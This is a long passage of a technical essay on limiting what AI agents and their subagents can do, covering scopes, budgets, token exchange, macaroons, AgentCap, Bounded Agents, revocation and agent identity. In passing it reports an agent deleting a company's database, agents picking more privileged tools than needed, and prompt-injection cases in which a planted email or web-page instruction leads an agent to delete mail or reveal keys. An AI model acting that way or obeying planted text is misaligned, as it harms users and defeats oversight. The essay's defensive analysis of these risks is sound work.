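A budget would have saved PocketOS's database only if it had counted deletions separately and allowed none, which amounts to a limit on actions. Budgets are useful when the harm comes from repeated use, as with emails, purchases and paid AI services. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent* reported that thieves ran up roughly $740,000 in AI usage with customers' stolen keys after Railway's October breach. A spending cap on each key would have limited the loss from that key.

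Budgets are harder to enforce than expiry times. Any server with a clock can check the expiry time in a signed token, but a budget needs a running count that every server consults. Zhou and Zhang point out that checking the remaining budget and reserving part of it must happen as one indivisible step, or two agents can both claim the last purchase. Retries also cause trouble, because the service may have completed a purchase even though the request timed out. Ordinary software resends the same request with the same identifier, so the service can recognize the duplicate, but an agent may make a new plan after the timeout and send a different request for the same item, which the service may not recognize as a duplicate.

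### Who chooses the scope

Someone has to set these limits for every task. People tend to grant too much access, as PocketOS did, because a broad token always works. AWS also warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever an access error appears and never narrowing them. It recommends a tool that drafts permissions from logs of past use. That suits an agent that does the same job every day, but if an agent's tasks vary, the drafted permissions will cover everything it has ever needed.

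Agents also choose more privileged tools when less privileged ones would do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents did this in over 30% of cases.

MiniScope, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, uses an algorithm to choose an agent's scopes. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call, computes a minimal set that covers the plan, and asks the user to approve any new scopes. It then gives the agent a session token and checks every call against the approved scopes. If a call passes, MiniScope attaches the user's real credential, which the agent never holds. Permissions granted for a session expire when it ends, unless the user chose "Always allow".

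The computation is an integer program. Let x(v) be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it does not:

minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that at least one selected scope allows each planned call

A scope's breadth is the number of methods it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a greater total breadth than picking scopes for all the calls together. Suppose scope P allows the first call and two other methods, Q allows the second call and three others, and R allows both calls and three others. P and Q have a total breadth of 7, while R has a breadth of 5. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are each allowed by more than one chain of scopes.

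MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to pick the scopes instead, proprietary models chose the best set for 70–83% of requests and open models for 20–34%. MiniScope's solver also found six real connectors (the links between AI assistants and services such as Gmail) with more access than they needed. All the requests were synthetic. In a simulated three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on the type of user. Users asked to confirm close to 60% of requests may well start approving them without reading.

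The number of methods a scope allows is also a crude measure of its power. Google Calendar's scope for reading public events allows more methods than its scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope ranks the public one as broader. An agent that needs only public events could therefore get access to private ones. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that they do not discuss whether there is only one best answer. There can be more than one, because permission to read 200 repositories does not include permission to write to one, or the reverse.

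A second approach compares the request for access with the user's own words. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a trusted proxy records the task before the agent sees it and passes it to the authorization server. When the agent asks for access to a tool, a language model at the server judges whether the task requires it. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on synthetic tasks built from the tools of 12 real servers, with both suitable and unsuitable requests.

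| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Approved tools that the task needed | Needed tools that the model approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 81% | 57% |

A task fails if the model refuses any tool it needs. If each task needs three tools and the model approves each tool 57% of the time, independent errors would block about 81% of tasks (1 − 0.57³). El Helou and colleagues report a false-negative rate of up to 78%. On tasks from a public dataset, which tend to spell out each step, the model approved 86% of needed tools even when a task needed three. These rates are probably out of date, because GPT-4o is far behind current models. The trade-off will remain, because tightening the matcher to let fewer unneeded tools through also blocks more legitimate work.

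Progent, a third system, checks conditions on each tool call, and Zhou and Zhang single out its rule that widening the policy requires approval. They also raise a problem that particularly affects MiniScope. The privilege a task needs depends on the plan, so even an exact solver can grant too much if the plan is needlessly intrusive. If the parent in the running example plans to search all 200 repositories for code related to the one it has to summarize, the plan requires read permission for all of them. Zhou and Zhang would have the planner first look for an adequate plan within the existing grant, and ask for more only if there is none.

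### When a model chooses

The containment argument starts from a grant that has already been chosen. If a language model writes the grant and makes it too broad, premise 5 can be false even though the services enforce every limit correctly. The engineer must therefore also trust the model that chooses the scope. Zhu and colleagues object to systems that let one model write the rules for another for this reason, since the rule-writing model can also make mistakes or be successfully attacked. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for broader access than the user intended.

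MiniScope avoids this only in part. Its solver is ordinary code, but the plan comes from an untrusted model. In one example, an email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver correctly finds that the new plan needs full access to the mailbox. The attack fails because the user sees the request for that access and refuses it, so the system's security depends on the user's attention.

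Training may help models choose narrower access for their subagents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. In one case, about a disputed boundary, it handed satellite images, survey data and legal text to three subagents. It gave each fewer tools and files than the untrained model had, and still completed the task. One case is little evidence of how often this works.

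A better safeguard is to cap what the model can choose. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, in which a model predicts what access the task will need before it reads any repository text or tool output. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a ceiling for the whole task. When the model later delegates a subtask, it proposes the subagent's grant in the same decision, but the grant must fit under the ceiling. An instruction planted in a file cannot raise the ceiling, because the model reads the file only after the ceiling is set. The prediction can still be too generous, either by mistake or because the user pasted in text containing an attack. Noyan proposes ceilings based on the agent's role, which do not depend on a prediction for each task.

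If the engineer's company set such a ceiling at read access to the ten repositories of the engineer's team, a model choosing the helper's grant could still include all ten when the helper needs only one, but it could not include the other 190 repositories, the sales database or the email account.

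## Passing a narrower credential to a subagent

Under Premise 3, the helper's grant must be narrower than the parent's, and the helper must be unable to widen it. To get a credential with these limits that services will enforce, the parent can ask the authorization server for a narrower token or derive one from the credential it already holds. Some recent designs instead put a program between the agents and the services to determine, on every request, what the helper may do.

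### Token exchange

Jones and colleagues define how to ask the authorization server for the new token. In the running example, the exchange goes like this:

1. The parent sends the server a *subject token*, which represents the party the work is for. Here that is the access token the engineer approved.
2. The parent adds an *actor token*, which identifies the party that will do the work, the helper.
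3. The parent names the service where the helper will use the new token and the scope the helper needs.
4. The server checks who is asking, validates both tokens and applies its own policy.
5. The server returns a new token, which the parent hands to the helper.

The standard lets a server skip the check on who is asking, but then anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. If the parent leaves out the actor token, the result is impersonation, and the code host sees only the engineer. With an actor token, the server can name both parties in the new token, though its policy decides whether it does. The claims in the helper's token might look like this:

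```
{
  "aud": "code-host",
  "sub": "engineer",
  "scope": "read:repository-17",
  "exp": 1796429700,
  "act": {
    "sub": "helper",
    "act": { "sub": "parent" }
  }
}
```

The subject ("sub") is still the engineer, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, the helper, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the parent. If the helper obtained a token for its own subagent, that subagent would become the outer actor, and the helper and parent would each move one level in.

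A related claim, "may_act", goes in the subject token and names a party that may act for the subject. The server can use it to refuse an exchange that would let anyone else do so. The claim suits a company with a fixed set of services better than it suits agents, because the server issued the engineer's token before the parent decided to start a helper. The claim can't name that helper unless the company gave it an identity in advance.

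### A chain of names does not limit access

If the server issues the same token but with a scope that covers reading and writing all 200 repositories, the helper can overwrite every one of them. The token still contains both "act" claims, so the code host can record that the helper acted for the engineer and that the parent came before it. Under the standard, however, a service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information only.

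Jones and colleagues mention a more narrowly scoped token as one possible result of an exchange, but they leave the security properties of tokens to each deployment. This matters for premise 3 because the subagent can send its own token back to the server and request one with a wider scope. The server will refuse that request only if it is configured to issue no more than the subject token allows.

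A parent can also request more access than it intended, because under the standard a request covers every listed scope at every listed service. If the parent wants a helper to read code and write to an issue tracker, and puts both in one request, it has also requested permission to write code. Using two separate exchanges avoids this.

The chain of names has weaknesses even as a record. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the path across several exchanges, and proposes six profiles to supply them. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), a related draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, makes the same point about systems that use the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent. Better records would help an investigator find out which agent passed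 a token to which, but the token's scope would still have to limit what each agent can do.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The construction needs only HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the string, and nobody can feasibly work out the key from the string.

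The code host keeps a secret root key K and gives each new macaroon a random identifier. It computes the first signature from these two. To add a restriction, which the paper calls a caveat, a holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = 17")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 15:15")
```

The parent holds the identifier and s0, which together let it do everything the engineer can do at the code host. It computes the other three lines itself and sends the helper the identifier, the three restrictions and s3, but not s0, s1 or s2. When the helper makes a request, the code host recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s3. It then checks that the request satisfies all three restrictions.

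The helper can add a fourth restriction, using s3 as the key. To remove the time limit, it would need s2, the key the parent used to compute s3, and HMAC does not let anyone recover a key from its output. If the helper deletes the words "time < 15:15" and keeps s3, the code host computes s2, finds that it doesn't match s3 and rejects the request. Adding "repository = any" does not widen the helper's access, since every restriction must hold.

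This makes the second half of premise 3 depend on cryptography instead of server policy, as long as the helper cannot find s0 in an inherited environment variable or anywhere else.

The parent can add any restriction, but the code host has to be able to check it. In Birgisson and colleagues' verification procedure, a request fails unless the service has confirmed every restriction. If the parent adds "branch = main" and the code host does not support branch restrictions, the helper gets a useless credential. That is safe, but the service still determines how narrow a usable credential can be, as it does with OAuth.

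A change to a service can also widen what existing credentials permit. Birgisson and colleagues consider a storage service that offers only reading and later adds a delete operation. Macaroons issued before the change may not restrict operations, so they would then permit deletion. The service can avoid this by denying the new operation to old macaroons or by writing a version number into each macaroon.

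### Biscuit and public keys

A service needs the root key to verify a macaroon, and anyone with the root key can create a macaroon with no restrictions. That is acceptable if the code host checks only its own credentials, but if a company wants thirty internal services to accept the same credential, a break-in at any of them would give the intruder unlimited access to all thirty.

Biscuit, a newer token format, solves this with public-key signatures, which a private key creates and a public key verifies. Any system that knows the root public key can check a token but cannot issue one. The token consists of blocks linked by a chain of signatures. Each block includes a public key for verifying the next one, and the token carries the matching private key. To narrow the token, the parent generates a new key pair, adds a block containing the new public key, signs it with the old private key, and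 replaces that key in the token with the new private key. The helper can add another block in the same way. It cannot remove the parent's block and continue the chain, because it never receives the old private key.

The main argument against public keys in 2014 was that they were slow. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds to compute an HMAC, 458 to sign with RSA, the usual public-key method at the time, and 54,000 to generate an RSA key pair. Biscuit uses Ed25519, which generates key pairs much faster, so the delay is now negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a request.

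Macaroons and Biscuit tokens are bearer credentials unless someone adds a restriction requiring the holder to prove it has a particular key. A limitation that matters more for agents is that a parent can derive a thousand narrower tokens without contacting any service, so no service has a record of how many exist. This is a problem for limits on quantity, such as calls or money, but not for limits on actions, resources or time, because a thousand subagents restricted to reading repository 17 still can't do anything else.

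### AgentCap

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, a design from November, put quantities into the credential and have a gateway keep count. An agent never calls a tool directly. It proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token for it. The engine checks seven things:

- nobody has sandboxed the agent
- the requested capability is in the catalog
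- sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, do not come only from untrusted text
- the policy allows the declared intent
- the agent's trust score is high enough
- the agent already holds tokens for any required earlier steps
- the new token would not complete a forbidden combination

The token is a signed JWT for one agent and one session that specifies an action, a resource, an expiry time and a call limit. In the sample policy for sending money, a token lasts 30 seconds and permits one call, and the agent must already have a token for checking the balance. The gateway checks each call against the token, the remaining budget and a record of revoked tokens before forwarding it to the tool.

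An agent can delegate its token to another agent if the policy has a rule for that pair of agent types. Write a for the action, r for the resource, b for the call budget, e for the expiry time and d for the number of further delegations allowed, with a prime mark for the child's token. The child's token is valid only if

a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

A child token can't have a larger budget or a later expiry time than its parent, so no descendant can exceed the original token's limits on either. Each delegation must also lower d, the number of generations allowed below a token, so every chain ends. For example, a token with d = 3 can have at most three generations below it.

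The delegating agent signs each new token. When the last agent in a chain makes a call, the gateway works back from that agent's token to the original. At each step it checks the signature, compares the token's limits with a snapshot of its parent's limits, and checks whether anyone has revoked the token. Finally it verifies the policy engine's signature on the original. Suresh and Gao measured a median of 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain. In their tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to escalate delegated access or reuse it in another session.

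Under this rule, a child's token can be almost as powerful as its parent's. It must have the same action and resource and may have the same budget and expiry time, but its depth must be smaller. If the parent in the running example delegates a token to read all 200 repositories, the helper can read all 200. To give the helper access only to repository 17, the parent must first get a token for that repository from the policy engine and delegate that one. AgentCap's rule guarantees that delegation never widens access, but the action and resource can be narrowed only when the engine issues a token.

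### Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, a design from August, narrows the scope at each delegation. A scope has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the prohibited combinations of actions X. Two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A subagent's scope combines its parent's scope with the scope configured for the subagent's role. The combined scope permits only what both scopes permit and prohibits every combination that either prohibits. A gateway outside the model calculates it, so an agent cannot choose a wider scope. For example, suppose the parent may read ten repositories, including repository 17, and the subagent's role covers repository 17 and five of another team's repositories that the parent may not read. The subagent can then read only repository 17.

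A scope lists resources and actions separately, so one that contains repositories 17 and 18 and the actions "read" and "write" permits both actions on both repositories. It cannot limit an agent to reading one and writing to the other. Muruaga offers an optional map of actions to resources, within the session's declared purpose, that can make that distinction.

Each session also has a budget with six ceilings, including limits on delegation depth, the number of irreversible effects and the cumulative "blast radius". To calculate the blast radius, the company gives each resource a score from 0 to 1. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people and systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the damage is to reverse and 20% on how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, an external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88.

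Let β_max(p) be the ceiling for agent p, and β_used(p) the amount already used up to that point in the chain. The agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources that are in its scope and that it can still afford:

BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p)}

The Blast Radius Monotonicity theorem states that this set never grows along a chain. If pᵢ received its access from pᵢ₋₁, then

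BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

The proof considers one delegation at a time. The child's resources are a subset of the parent's because they are an intersection with the parent's. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, because ceilings can only fall, and its used amount is at least as large, because it inherits everything the parent has used. The child therefore has no more left than the parent, so any resource that fits within the child's remaining amount also fits within the parent's. The child's blast radius is the intersection of two sets, its resources and those that fit within its remaining amount. Each set lies inside the parent's corresponding set, so the child's blast radius lies inside the parent's. The same argument applies at the next delegation.

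The child's count must start at the amount its parent has already used. Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.7. It has 0.3 left, so it can no longer send an external email, which scores 0.78. It then starts a child with a lower ceiling of 0.8 and email in its scope. If the child's count started at zero, the child would have 0.8 available and could send the email that the parent cannot. Starting at 0.7 leaves the child only 0.1, so the gateway refuses the email.

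The child's used amount has to rise whenever the parent's does, so copying the parent's used amount once, when the child starts, isn't enough if the parent keeps working. For example, a parent that has used 0.1 of 1.0 could start a child with the same ceiling and used amount, then use another 0.4 itself. The parent would have 0.5 left and the child 0.9, which breaks the theorem's condition.

The theorem also allows the blast radius to stay the same through every delegation. Muruaga's suggested default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each delegation, but this removes a resource only if its score exceeds the new ceiling. Most of the experiments in *Bounded Agents* concern forbidden combinations of permitted actions, but 99 scenarios tested chains of two to eight delegations, and all gave the expected result.

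### A chain with numbers

The next table applies these rules to the six-part grants from the previous section, across three delegations in the running example. The company lets the parent read the ten repositories of the engineer's team for this task. The helper starts its own subagent to read the documentation folder.

| Party | Access | Forbidden combinations | Time | Calls | Further delegations |
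|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 402 permissions | None | No limit | No limit | 3 |
| Parent | Read 10 repositories | Reading code and sending email | 60 minutes | 300 | 2 |
| Helper | Read 1 repository | The same, and reading code and posting to the web | 15 minutes | 100 | 1 |
| Helper's subagent | Read 1 folder in it | The same two | 5 minutes | 40 | 0 |

Each row's grant stays within the limits of the one above it. If the last subagent asks for 20 minutes or for permission to write, the request fails. That subagent also cannot start another agent that has its own grant.

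Now suppose the parent has made 180 of its 300 calls and starts two helpers instead of one. It has 120 calls left and gives each helper a budget of 120. Each budget is no larger than the parent's, so AgentCap's rule accepts both. But the helpers can make 240 calls between them, and the parent can still make its own 120. With the 180 already made, the total can reach 540 calls, even though the limit is 300.

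The problem grows with each level of subagents. If each helper starts two subagents and gives each a budget of 120 calls, seven agents hold 120 calls each. Together they can make 840 more calls, for a total of 1,020, even though no token grants more than the one above it.

Suresh and Gao give no rule for dividing a budget among siblings. The monotonicity theorem does not prevent siblings from together exceeding their parent's budget, because it applies only between each agent and the one directly above it, and each sibling can satisfy it individually. Muruaga has the gateway track budgets and update them before each action, so an implementation could keep one count for the whole session, but the theorem would also hold if every branch had its own count. Zhou and Zhang's double-purchase example is the same error with a budget of one.

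One remedy is to divide the budget. A parent with 120 calls gives two helpers 50 each and keeps 20, and the system subtracts the 100 from the parent's budget as soon as it issues the tokens. The helpers' budgets plus what the parent keeps may not exceed what the parent had. This requires no shared count afterwards, but a helper with a long file to read may run out while the other has 40 calls to spare.

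The other remedy is a shared counter. Each call counts against the budget of the agent that makes it and of every agent above it in the tree, and the gateway refuses the call if any of those budgets is empty. Both helpers can then have a nominal budget of 120 each, and the group still stops after 120 calls. As with any call budget, the gateway must check and subtract in one indivisible step. Macaroons could support this too, because all macaroons derived from the same original carry its identifier, and the code host could keep one count of calls for that identifier.

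Premise 3 holds for every agent in the overspending tree because it compares only one grant with one parent. The overspending falls under premise 5, which covers combinations of permitted actions. To limit spending on a whole task, a company has to track the total spent by all the agents working on it.

### A graph instead of tokens

Ibrahim and Li object to putting the limits in tokens, because a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it. In their design, published in June 2026, a central engine keeps a graph of users, agents, sessions and resources. When the engineer delegates to the parent, the engine links them in the graph, possibly with a condition such as an expiry time. It adds another link when the parent delegates to the helper. The engine looks up this chain on each request, so no credential has to contain it.

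An agent may read a resource if two conditions hold. The agent must have an active session in a scope, such as a project or department, that covers the resource, and a chain of valid links must lead from a human who may read the resource to the agent. Ibrahim and Li prove that the engine allows an agent's request only if both conditions hold.

The proof establishes where access comes from, but not that it shrinks along the way. The engineer can read all 200 repositories, so the chain from engineer to parent to helper passes the second test for all 200. The scope of the helper's session is what confines it to repository 17. If somebody opens that session with company-wide scope, the helper can read everything the engineer can. Ibrahim and Li leave each field of use to set its own rule for comparing scopes, so a company that adopts the graph has to write its own version of the narrowing that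 Muruaga's intersection provides.

As stated, the theorem also requires only that *some* human with access starts a chain. If two engineers share one parent agent, the second engineer's delegation could authorize a request made during the first engineer's task. The agent could then become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Using a separate agent identity for each task would prevent this.

The engine has to answer every request, so its speed matters. In the largest test, with 786,000 relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The mean check took 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were much slower.

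### Revoking access along a chain

Suppose the engineer notices that the parent is behaving strangely and stops it one minute after it gave the helper a 15-minute token. Ending the parent's process doesn't invalidate that token. With token exchange, revoking the parent's own token may not invalidate it either, because Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a single event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A particular server may pass revocations on, but the standard doesn't require it. The helper has 14 minutes left, enough for 38 actions at the rate of the July intrusion.

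Even if the server marks the helper's token as revoked, the code host may keep accepting it until it expires, because the code host can verify a self-contained token without contacting the issuer. To detect the revocation, the code host would have to check each token with the issuer or download a list of revoked tokens. Both take extra time and make the code host depend on the issuer.

Expiry may not end a helper's access if the helper can exchange its token for a new one. The standard allows the old token's expiry time to influence the new one's but doesn't require it to. If the server grants a fresh 15 minutes at every exchange, the helper can renew its access indefinitely after the parent has gone. AgentCap prevents this by requiring the new credential to expire no later than the old one (e′ ≤ e).

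A code host that stores the root keys of its macaroons in a database can revoke every macaroon derived from a key by deleting that key. Each one fails at its next use because the host can no longer recompute its HMAC chain. But this cuts off the parent and all its helpers together. Biscuit's documentation likewise warns that revoking a token before it expires requires somebody to keep a record outside the token.

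To stop one branch, the parent's harness can use what Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat, a restriction that requires fresh proof from another service. The harness chooses a new key and encrypts one copy for a checking service, together with a condition such as "task 17 is still running". It encrypts a second copy using the macaroon's current signature as the encryption key, which the code host can recompute. It then adds both encrypted copies to the helper's macaroon as a restriction. The helper sends the first copy to the checking service, which confirms the condition and returns a short-lived proof built from the key. The code host decrypts the second copy to recover the key and verifies the proof with it.

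If each proof lasts 30 seconds, the helper loses access within 30 seconds after the checking service stops issuing them. At the July rate, the helper could take one more action in that time. The code host doesn't need a connection to the checking service, but the helper does. An outage of that service would therefore stop legitimate work too.

AgentCap's gateway checks for revocation at every step of the chain, so revoking the parent's token also disables the tokens below it at their next call. The system can also revoke tokens automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score for every refused or anomalous call. Three such calls in a row lower the score to 0.27, which is below the default threshold of 0.3, so the system revokes all of the agent's tokens and sandboxes it.

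In the graph design, the engineer removes the link to the parent. The next check finds no chain from the engineer to the helper, so everything below the removed link loses access. If a second agent had also delegated to the helper, that chain would still be valid, and the engineer would have to find and remove it too.

| Design | When the helper loses access after someone revokes the parent's | What the check depends on |
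|---|---|---|
| Token exchange with self-contained tokens | When the helper's token expires | A clock and a public key |
| Macaroons, root key deleted | At its next request, along with all its siblings | The code host's key database |
| Macaroons with a 30-second proof | Within 30 seconds, once the proofs stop | The checking service |
| AgentCap | At its next call | The gateway's revocation record |
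| Delegation graph | At its next request, unless another chain remains | The central engine |

All of these except expiry need a person or program to trigger them, so even a company that can revoke credentials immediately needs short lifetimes as a backstop, as it does with per-task keys.

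## Identities for agents and for the processes they start

A service can revoke one helper's access, or hold it to a smaller grant than its parent's, only if it can tell the helper from the parent. Premise 4 depends on this too. If the helper presents the parent's credential, a service that checks every request will still check the helper's requests against the parent's grant.

A service might check which user a request is for (in the running example, the engineer), which application sent it (the company's coding agent), which running copy of that application sent it (the process that started at 3 p.m. on the engineer's laptop), and which model chose the action. Most identity schemes cover only some of these.

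| Question | Usual evidence | What can change without the service noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Which user? | A login, recorded in the token's subject claim | The application, the process and the model |
| Which application? | A registered client name with a key or secret | The process and the model |
| Which running instance? | A short-lived certificate or token for the process | The model and its instructions |
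| Which model? | Usually only a statement by whoever runs it | The model |

South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions, for instance in a group chat.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. With a shared key, the service can identify little beyond the account the key belongs to.

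### Workload identity with SPIFFE

A workload is a running program, such as a harness or a web server. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for identifying workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. NIST's concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. Their main attraction is that a harness needs no stored secret to get its identity:

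1. A SPIRE program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider signed.
2. The harness connects to this program through a socket that works only within the machine, and requests an identity.
3. The SPIRE program asks the operating system which process is at the other end. It looks up facts about the process, such as its user account, the container image it started from, or a hash (a short fingerprint) of its executable file.
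4. It compares these facts with rules that an administrator wrote in advance. One rule might give the name "coding-agent" to any process that runs under the account "agents" from a file with a certain hash.
5. If a rule matches, the harness receives a document with that name.

Steps 1 and 3 are forms of attestation, which means collecting evidence about a machine or program from a source other than the program itself. The document, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), is either an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, or a signed JWT. By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its JWTs five minutes, but a company can change both. The JWT is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it, whereas a copied certificate is useless without its private key.

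Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but it supplies only a name, so each service still has to decide what an agent named "coding-agent" may do. They also point out that SPIFFE "authenticates the container and not the content", so the harness gets the same identity document whatever prompt or model it is running.

The administrator's rules determine how well SPIFFE separates a helper from its parent. If the rule checks only the user account, a helper running under that account can connect to the same socket and receive the parent's identity. Adding the executable's hash to the rule excludes a helper that is a different program. But if the parent and the helper are both Python scripts, the executable for both is the Python interpreter, so the hashes match.

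Two processes on one machine that match the same workload identity rule get the same name, and SPIRE normally gives them the same certificate and key as well. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of one agent without enrolling each copy, but this is too optimistic for helpers on a laptop.

### Tokens bound to a key

A key-bound token contains the fingerprint of a public key. The service accepts the token only from a client that proves it can use the matching private key.

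A client can prove this with mutual TLS. It presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection, and the service compares the certificate's fingerprint with the one in the token. An SVID can serve as the certificate.

The other common way is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the client signs a small statement for each request. For the helper's request to read one file, the statement might contain:

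```
{
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "code-host/repository-17/readme",
  "iat": 1796428860,
  "jti": "k3v9-0281",
  "ath": "fingerprint of the access token"
}
```

The signed statement's fields give the request's method, its address, the time, a unique number and the accompanying token. The code host checks the signature, compares the fields with the actual request, and confirms that the signing key is the one named in the token. A thief who copies the statement cannot use it to read another file. If the code host stores the unique numbers, the thief also cannot use the statement a second time.

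NIST recommends DPoP for agents because it protects against many kinds of token theft. Someone who finds a bound token in a log can't use it without the key it is bound to. But the key needs better protection than the token had. In the Railway breach, the attacker could read files on a build machine, so a key stored in a file there might have leaked along with the credential.

Binding a token to a key also prevents a parent from giving a helper access by copying its token across. Instead, the helper should generate its own key pair, and the authorization server should issue a narrower token bound to the helper's public key. The code host can then tell the parent and helper apart by their keys.

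### When the child can use the parent's key

All of this assumes that the helper cannot use the parent's key. A subprocess under the same user account usually can.

| Situation | Bearer token | Token bound to a key in a file | Token bound to a key in a security chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief finds the token in a log | Works | Fails | Fails |
| A child under the same account uses the token | Works | Works, because the child can read the key file | Usually works, because the child can ask the chip to sign |
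| The child sends everything it can copy to another machine | Works there | Works there | Fails there |
| A sandboxed child has the token but cannot reach the key | Works | Fails | Fails |

A security chip never releases the key, but it signs for any program the operating system allows to use it. The operating system often decides this by user account. In the second row, the code host receives a valid token and a valid proof, and its log lists the parent as the requester.

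Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose keeping the keys in a wallet, a separate process that accepts only a fixed set of typed requests and returns signed results. They mainly worry that an instruction planted in a web page could make a model reveal a key, which it cannot do if the key never enters its context. They expect the wallet to reduce this risk but not eliminate it. The wallet has the same weakness as the chip, because it will also sign for a helper if it recognizes callers by their user account.

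The parent could instead keep the key out of the helper's reach and sign one DPoP statement at a time. This gives limited protection because the statement does not cover the body of a request. At Railway, every API operation goes to a single address, and the body determines whether the request changes a domain or deletes a volume. If Railway used DPoP, a helper with the token could ask for a signature on a domain change and then use it to send a deletion. To prevent this, the parent would have to check the body and send the request itself.

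### How agent schemes treat a subagent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with tokens for agents. The user gets an ordinary ID token by logging in. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and describes its properties, including its limitations. A delegation token from the user links these two tokens and lists what the agent may do. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent and check whom the agent acts for and what that person permitted.

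An agent's description can matter as much as its name. In one example, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with a physician's credentials. The portal gives it a record that includes a video assessment, which the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limits, it could have requested that a human review the video. But whoever controls the agent's keys can keep presenting the same description after changing the model.

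Under this scheme, a subagent needs its own agent-ID token and delegation token to appear as a separate party. If the parent shares its tokens instead, the service can identify only the parent.

Blueprints and agent identities are the two main kinds of object in Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, part of its identity service for companies. A blueprint describes a kind of agent and holds the credentials for logging in. A company creates agent identities from the blueprint to represent individual agents. Each identity has its own permissions and its own name in the logs, but no credentials. To act as a particular agent, the software logs in with the blueprint's credential and requests a token for that agent's identity. An administrator can block a single agent, or disable the blueprint and stop every agent made from it.

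The company in the running example could give the parent one agent identity and the helper another, with read access to one repository. The code host's log would then list their actions under separate identities. But any process that can use the blueprint's credential can request a token for any agent identity made from that blueprint. If the parent holds the credential and the helper can find it, the helper can request a token for the parent's identity. A separate program that neither agent controls should hold the credential and give each agent only its own token.

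The Agent Identity Protocol, a 2026 proposal, puts identity and delegated permission in the same token. A signed JWT covers a single step. For longer chains, the protocol uses a Biscuit token, in which a subagent appears as a new block.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, requires services to validate the entire delegation chain, and each delegation must stay within the delegator's permissions. It recommends that agents authenticate with key pairs or mutual TLS, possibly with attestation evidence, and advises against shared secrets.

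Subramanian and Sengupta work through an example with several subagents. A traveler gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token with a $1,500 limit, tied to the flight agent's key and linked to the coordinator's own token. At first the token lets the flight agent hold seats but not pay for them. When the flight agent uses the token, the booking service can ask it to sign a random string to confirm its identity. The service can then follow the links back to the traveler and refuse the request if anyone along the way has revoked a grant.

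In all of these schemes, only the parent agent is visible to the service unless somebody gives the subagent an identity or adds it to the chain.

### The standards in late 2026

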